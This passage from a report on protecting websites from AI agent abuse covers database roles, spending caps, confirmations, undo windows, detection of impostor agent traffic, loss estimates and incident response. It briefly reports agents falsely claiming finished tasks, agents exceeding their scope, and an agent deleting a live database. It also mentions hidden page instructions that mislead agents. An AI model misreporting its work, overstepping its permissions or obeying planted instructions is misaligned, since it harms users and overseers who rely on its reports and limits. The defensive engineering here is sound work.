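A payout change during a booking task fails the third condition, and the site doesn't have to find out who wrote the instruction.

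### Putting the limit next to the data

A limit in the database still applies if a developer forgets a check on one of a website's pages. It also applies when a filter fails, as one did in a PostgreSQL server for AI agents from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security notice from September, explains that the server's list of forbidden commands was incomplete. Someone who hadn't signed in could change data that was supposed to be read-only by hiding a command in material that a signed-in user submitted.

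AWS corrected the list, but it says "the strongest control" is for the owner to connect the server through a dedicated database role, an account with only the privileges the agent needs. An agent that only reads data needs permission to connect, to use the relevant part of the database and to run SELECT. Its role should also open every transaction as read-only. The server should never connect as a superuser, which can ignore row-level security, read stored credentials and end other people's sessions.

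Withholding write permission from a reading role matters more than setting a read-only default, because a PostgreSQL session can switch off that default but can't grant itself new privileges. The owner should also check which stored functions the role may call, because some run with their creator's permissions and could let the role write anyway.

The hotel site could use three database roles. One reads rooms, the second also adds bookings, and the third changes payout accounts. Only the code that handles Marta's own confirmation uses the third, so a fault in the booking page can't redirect anyone's income because the database rejects the command. Row-level security can further restrict the booking role to the current user's records. The site then has to tell the database who the current user is, and the agent must not be able to change that setting, so the method is a poor fit for a server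 that runs whatever SQL an agent writes.

The site must also enforce spending limits when requests arrive simultaneously. Suppose Marta's agent may spend €200 and sends two bookings of €150 at the same moment. If the site checks both bookings before recording either, each appears to be within the limit and both go through. The site has to check the total and record the new booking in one database transaction that makes the second request wait for the first.

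Hardly any research has tested websites with a separate limit for each agent. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) presents a prototype. The user assigns each agent a high, medium or low trust level and decides which personal details agents at that level may see. A separate server gives the agent a secret key, and the agent proves to the website that it has the key without sending it. In the examples, sessions last two hours for high-trust agents and five minutes for low-trust agents.

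Each condition and trust level had five trials. The website admitted every agent with the right key and none with a wrong key. A low-trust agent could read the user's email address, but when it requested the phone number, the website refused and returned code 403. The website ended every session on time.

The test's narrow scope is a bigger limitation than its small number of trials. The website's checks are ordinary code, so running the same check five times adds little, and a wider variety of requests would have been more informative. The agents all used one model, everything ran on one computer system, and the purchase was simulated. The test covered access limits on reading personal details, but no agent tried to change or delete a record it wasn't allowed to touch, and nobody planted hidden instructions. The prototype also gave a trusted agent the user's card details to complete the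 purchase, which AP2's payment tokens are meant to avoid.

### Asking again and leaving a way back

A confirmation is useful only if the agent can't give it. The site should send the confirmation request outside the agent's session, and ordinary code should display it, as on AP2's trusted screen. If Marta's agent also controls her phone, a button isn't enough, and the site should require her fingerprint or face.

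The approval should apply to exact values. When Marta approves a new payout account, the site should store that account number with her approval and refuse any other. Otherwise, an agent could show her one number and submit another. The site should also ask for approval rarely, because a user who has to approve every search will soon approve everything without reading it, including a new payout account.

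Caps limit the damage from mistaken actions that seem too minor to need confirmation. They should apply to Marta's whole account as well as to each token, or an agent could avoid them by requesting a new token for every booking. An account-wide cap also covers agents that use her cookie and never identify themselves.

The site should send the user a receipt, because an agent's report may be wrong. In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues studied, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. The hotel site's receipt should state the action, the amount, the agent if known, and how to reverse the action. After a change of contact details, the site should send the receipt to the old address, because an attacker may control the new one.

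Delaying a deletion gives the user time to undo it before it becomes permanent. The site hides Marta's account at once but keeps the data for two weeks so she can restore it. The delay has to cover every route to deletion, including requests sent directly by programs, and no agent's token should be able to shorten it. Similarly, the site can accept a new payout account but hold transfers to it for three days.

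Backups cover failures that the other measures miss, such as a fault in the deletion code. They need their own credentials, kept away from the live system, because PocketOS's token could delete its ordinary backups along with the data. The owner should also practise restoring a backup, since one that has never been restored may be incomplete.

### The hotel-booking site, request by request

The hotel site would apply these measures through the following rules. The amounts and times are examples, and an owner would set them based on the site's own losses and complaints.

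| Request | Required proof | Limit | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| View a room | None | Requests per minute | Nothing to undo |
| List Marta's bookings | Token that permits reading | Marta's bookings only, for 15 minutes | Cancel the token, though the site can't take back what the agent has read |
| Book a room | Token based on Marta's approval | One booking, at most €200, within 15 minutes | Free cancellation for one hour |
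| Cancel a booking | Token that names the booking | That booking only | The site holds the room for one hour |
| Change the payout account | Marta's approval of the new number on her phone | No agent's token covers it | Restore the old account while the site holds transfers for three days |
| Delete the account | Marta's approval on her phone | No agent's token covers it | Restore within two weeks, then from backup |

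Marta sends no token when she books in her browser, and neither does an agent using her cookie. The site can accept the cookie for the first four requests, within the caps on her account, and ask her to confirm anything unusual. The rule for the last two requests is the same whoever sends them.

The owner should test each rule on a copy of the site:

| Request | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
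| View a room | Send ten times the permitted number of requests | The site slows down or refuses the excess |
| List Marta's bookings | Use Marta's token to request another guest's bookings | Code 403 and no data |
| Book a room | Send a booking with a token that permits only reading | Code 403, no booking and no charge |
| Book a room | Send two €150 bookings at once under a €200 limit | Only one booking succeeds |
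| Cancel a booking | Use a token for one booking to cancel another | Code 403, and both bookings remain |
| Change the payout account | Approve one account number and submit another | The old account stays in place |
| Delete the account | Delete it, restore it on day 13, then try to erase the backup with the live site's credentials | Every listing returns, and the backup system refuses |

For each refusal, the tester should check the database as well as the response, because a badly ordered program can make the change before returning a 403 code.

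The test with the read-only token needs a second run with the website's own permission check switched off. In the first run, the website refuses the booking before any command reaches the database, so the test would pass even if the reading role had full control. In the second run, only the database role can block the booking, and the booking should still fail.

Every test also needs a counterpart in which the agent has valid permission, such as a €150 booking with a token that allows it, because a site that refused every agent would pass almost all the tests in the table.

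## Detecting abuse, measuring the damage and responding

The owner of a site with these limits still has to notice attacks, measure the damage and repair whatever the attackers changed. Attackers who targeted an online marketplace in October 2026 used the name of a well-known AI agent but were unusually easy to notice.

### A sign-in page and nothing else

In one week, a credential stuffing attack sent 414,210 visits to a marketplace under the name of a widely used consumer agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, according to Pogorelec, who names neither the marketplace nor the agent.

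Their choice of page was the clearest sign. In Cequence's sample of genuine agent visits, only about one in seven involved anything beyond reading pages or comparing products, and signing in was just one of those other activities. Even if 15 percent of genuine visits went straight to a sign-in page, the chance that ten unrelated visits would all do so is 0.15 to the power of ten, or about six in a billion. The attack averaged 41 visits a minute, so the marketplace could have had good reason for suspicion within the first minute. This calculation is rough, because visits aren't always unrelated and agents sign in more often on some sites than on others. Owners should measure what share of genuine agent visits to their own sites normally go straight to a sign-in page.

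The login errors were weaker evidence on their own, because people mistype passwords and a genuine agent with an out-of-date password might retry all night. But that agent would fail on only one account, while credential stuffing usually tries many accounts a few times each. A site owner can tell the two apart by counting the accounts with failed logins.

The volume was also suspicious. The marketplace received about 1.5 times as many visits under this one name as Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries that week. A popular agent is unlikely to bring that many customers to one marketplace without any of them looking at a product.

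Checking the visitors' addresses or signatures might have exposed the false name, if the real agent's operator offered either kind of proof. Those checks wouldn't have caught a thief trying the same passwords through the genuine agent. Monitoring what the visitors did would have caught both kinds of abuse.

### 3.51 million blocked logins

Behaviour can reveal automation without showing whether it is malicious. Pogorelec also reports that a global consumer brand blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and that about 82 percent of this traffic scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. This appears to be a larger attack of the same kind.

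*When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, 2026) describes logins to a brand's accounts that came from an open-source library. AI assistants and home automation systems used the library to sign in for legitimate users and fetch their data. Harrell, who works for Cequence, writes that such programs use valid credentials, and mentions no stolen passwords. The traffic, with up to 241,000 blocked attempts in a day, was a problem for the brand because it increased the cloud bill and because the accounts held health and fitness data.

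Most of these programs didn't use a browser. They sent passwords directly to the sign-in address for the brand's mobile app, so detection code on a web page could not examine them. Many companies have this weakness. Fingerprint, which sells device identification, surveyed 300 leaders at US financial companies (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*). Sixty-one percent said their organisations still relied on code in web pages or apps to detect automation. Although 95 percent were confident that they could tell genuine assistants from impostors, only 45 percent reported detecting and stopping impostors in real time.

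Cequence looked instead at how the programs handled cookies, which differed from how people's browsers do. This difference accounted for 3.09 million of the blocks, from just 118 software fingerprints. Some individual fingerprints appeared in sign-ins from dozens of countries at once.

The 82 percent figure is hard to interpret because Cequence calculated it from the attempts it had blocked, so a low score could mean either that the scoring system had missed a bot or that Cequence had blocked a person by mistake. *What the Rest of the Industry Isn't Telling You* (Siefker, 2026), also written for Cequence, claims that the blocking disrupted no legitimate customers. But Siefker writes that real people were using the assistants, and Harrell puts the number of people behind the traffic in the hundreds of thousands. Some of them presumably lost a tool they relied on. The brand could have offered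 them a rate-limited token that could only read their own data, so that they no longer had to give their passwords to third-party software.

### Where extra checks matter most

Harrell advises companies to treat AI agents as bots whatever their intent. Pogorelec reports that Cequence later advised reserving extra verification and strict rate limits for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. The sample of genuine visits supports this later advice, because a site owner who challenged every agent would interrupt about six visits that only read pages for each visit that did more.

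HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found a similar pattern in 2025, with 77 percent of agents' activity on product and search pages, 8.8 percent on account pages, 5 percent on sign-in pages and 2.3 percent at checkout. Abu-Fadel reports that in a DataDome sample of traffic from Meta's Muse, 8.9 percent of requests reached sensitive functions such as sign-in, payment and forms. Cequence counted visits and DataDome counted requests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But in each sample, a small minority of the traffic reached pages where an impostor could move money or take over an account.

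### What kinds of damage services suffer

DataDome sorted the malicious bot traffic on its customers' sites between July 2025 and June 2026 by type. Rijo reports that this traffic made up 15.42 percent of all requests, which gives the shares in the last column:

| Type of attack | Share of malicious bot requests | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping | 70.9% | 10.9% |
| Flooding a site to overload it | 12.7% | 2.0% |
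| Spam | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Credential stuffing | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Payment fraud | At most 0.6% | At most 0.1% |
| Scalping (buying scarce goods to resell) | 0.2% | 0.03% |

These figures cover all malicious bots, not just those posing as AI agents, and they count attempts that DataDome blocked as well as those that succeeded. They also provide little information about cost.

The best loss figure is for account takeover, to which Americans reported losing $359.7 million in 2025, according to the FBI figures in Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That total isn't specific to AI agents. HUMAN Security counted an average of 402,000 attempts per organisation in 2025 to compromise accounts after sign-in, more than four times the 2024 average. A few heavily attacked companies may account for much of that average.

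The available figures on fraudulent purchases show how much they have grown but not how much money is lost. HUMAN Security found that carding, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers at checkout, had grown by 250 percent since 2022. Scalping is a tiny share of traffic, but a bot needs only one successful purchase to take the last ticket. Akamai warns that ordinary AI agents can now do what once took a custom-built bot, such as buying up limited-edition trainers. Bots can also hold stock without paying for it, for example by blocking a hotel room with an unfinished booking. Akamai lists inventory manipulation among the ways bots harm shops, but there seems to be no figure for what held stock costs them.

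Scraping accounted for nearly one in five visits to the median HUMAN Security customer in 2025. DataDome's figure is lower, at 10.9 percent, but DataDome adds up requests across all its customers, so a few very large sites could pull its figure down.

Genuine agents also add to server load. *Spoofed AI agents flood websites, straining defences* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agents made 9.75 percent of one DataDome customer's requests over 30 days, nearly eight times the 1.25 percent average that DataDome later reported for all its customers. A single prompt can also cause a burst of traffic. For DataDome's *The Great Masquerade* (2025), researchers asked the chatbot Grok to fetch one page, and the site received 16 requests from 12 addresses. Seven of the requests arrived within one second.

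Figures for lost or altered data are the weakest. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA, but the percentage doesn't measure how often data is lost, because an agent can exceed its scope without changing anything, for example by reading a file it was not supposed to open. The best evidence of such damage is still individual cases, such as the deletion of PocketOS's live database.

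Honest customers who are turned away are also hard to count, because they may simply buy elsewhere. In Fingerprint's survey, 40 percent of respondents said their main fear was losing customers by blocking genuine assistants, but that figure doesn't measure how many customers leave. Lagonsin reports that Arkose judged only 7.9 percent of known bot sessions to be legitimate, compared with 77.4 percent of AI agent sessions. A site that applied its rules for ordinary bots to agents could therefore turn away many more customers than it expected.

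### A loss estimate with its assumptions

Pogorelec reports no opened accounts and no stolen money in the marketplace case. An owner can still estimate what an attack of that size might cost if some of the passwords worked. The expected loss is

N × s × (p × L + c),

where the letters stand for these quantities:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| N, password attempts | 414,210 | Reported visits, assuming one attempt per visit |
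| s, success rate | 0.1% | Assumption |
| p, share of opened accounts that the thief takes money from | 10% | Assumption |
| L, loss from each of those accounts | €300 | Assumption |
| c, support and repair for every opened account | €20 | Assumption |

The attackers would open about 414 accounts, assuming that each successful attempt opened a different one. They would take money from about 41 of them, for a loss of roughly €12,400. Support and repair for all 414 would add about €8,300, bringing the total to €20,700.

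The success rate is the least certain assumption, and the estimated loss is proportional to it. The loss would be about €2,100 at a rate of 0.01 percent and about €207,000 at 1 percent. The marketplace case doesn't support 0.1 percent. If every error meant that the site had checked the password and found it wrong, even a rate of 0.001 percent would be unlikely, because it should have produced about four successes. But a site may also return an error when it refuses an attempt without checking the password, and in that case the errors don't show how many of the stolen passwords would have worked.

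The formula can also be used to estimate how much a defence would save. Suppose confirming payments and payout changes on the account holder's phone cut p from 10 to 1 percent. At the 0.1 percent success rate, the total would fall to about €9,500, most of it for support and repair. Slowing sign-in attempts after repeated failures would reduce those costs too, because fewer attempts would reach a password check.

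The same formula would be wrong for the consumer brand. Applying a 0.1 percent success rate to its 3.51 million login attempts would suggest 3,510 stolen accounts, but those logins apparently came from the account holders' own software.

### The loss figures that nobody has

Official crime figures don't provide the missing data. IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime complaints, does not include the impersonation or misuse of AI agents in its list of the ten costliest crime types of 2025. The list also omits account takeover, even though its losses of $359.7 million exceed the $282 million for credit card and cheque fraud, which ranks tenth. IC3 therefore seems to count account takeover separately from the main crime types, so adding its losses to theirs could count some twice.

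The FBI reported AI-related scams as a group for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. But the methods in KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) are fake profiles and videos, cloned voices and forged identity documents, not agents on websites. Using the $40,000 average as L in the estimate would make the loss from each account more than 100 times larger, based on a different crime.

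Security companies mostly count attempts, because they can see requests but usually not what happens to the money. A victim may know what it lost without knowing that an agent was involved. According to Arkose Labs, only 26 percent of enterprise leaders are very confident that they could prove an AI agent caused a security or fraud incident. Until more of them can prove this, any total for losses through AI agents will be partly guesswork.

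### What the logs must record

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that more than two thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish an AI agent's actions from a person's. Much of this is a problem of record-keeping. For every sign-in attempt and state-changing request, a service should record:

- the time, the full network address and the name the visitor gave
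- the result of any address or signature check, with the key identifier
- the account, and an identifier for the session or token
- the action, with the old and new values
- the outcome, including whether the service actually checked the password

The service should save the result of an identity check when it runs the check, because operators change their keys and address lists, so the same check could give a different result a month later. It should not log passwords, cookies or complete tokens, which a thief could reuse.

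These records help the owner tell an impostor from a genuine agent that someone has misused:

| Evidence | Impostor | Misused genuine agent |
|---|---|---|
| Address or signature check | Fails, if the real agent offers proof | Passes, if the agent offers proof |
| Start of the session | Often many failed sign-ins across many accounts | Usually the user's own sign-in or a token the user approved |
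| Earlier requests | Often none outside the sign-in page | Often an ordinary task, such as comparing rooms |
| Operator's own records | No matching session | A session with the same times and requests |

A request that fails an identity check may still come from the real agent if that agent signs only some of its requests or runs on users' own computers. The stated name may not identify the agent either. None of the 16 requests that Grok triggered mentioned Grok, and some used the name of an iPhone browser. The operator's records are the best evidence, if the operator keeps them and agrees to check them.

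If a thief may have used a genuine agent with a stolen password, the site's owner has to compare the sign-in with the account's history and ask the account holder. If hidden text on a page misled the agent instead, the page may contain the proof. A hotel site, for example, should keep old versions of its room descriptions, because whoever planted the instruction could remove it before anyone looks.

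### Responding in order

Suppose the hotel site discovers one morning that someone has cancelled 200 bookings from guests' accounts overnight, in sessions that used the name of a well-known agent. The owner should respond in this order:

1. Restrict the affected action. The site asks every account holder to confirm cancellations by phone but leaves searches and new bookings open. The restriction applies to all visitors, because an attacker who finds one agent's name blocked can use another.
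2. Revoke tokens. The site ends all sessions on the affected accounts and cancels every token that agents hold for them. Changing the passwords may not be enough, since an open session can outlast the password that started it. The site keeps a record of each cancelled token, because investigators will need to know which agent held it.
3. Preserve logs. The site copies the logs to storage that its ordinary credentials can't change, and turns off automatic deletion. It also requests the logs of the company that filters its traffic, which may keep them for only a few days.
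4. Tell the operator whose name the visitors used. The site sends the times, network addresses, requested pages and any key identifiers, but no passwords or guest details. If the operator finds no matching sessions, the visitors were probably impostors. If it does find them, it can suspend the customer responsible or fix the fault that misled its agent.
5. Notify users. The site uses the contact details from before the attack and tells each guest what changed and what to do next. Guests whose passwords worked for the attacker should replace them everywhere they use them.
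6. Restore data. The site reinstates each cancelled booking from the old values in the log. Reloading last night's backup would also erase every genuine booking made since. Where another guest has already taken the room, the site has to find an alternative or pay compensation.

Restoring the bookings comes last because an attacker with a working session could cancel them again, and because the repair could overwrite evidence. The other steps can overlap. If the logs are about to expire, for example, one person should copy them while another restricts cancellations.

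A company can't always wait for the operator's answer before it notifies others, either. In the European Union, it generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

Before lifting the restriction, the owner should try to cancel a test booking with one of the revoked tokens. The site should refuse, and the booking should still be in the database.
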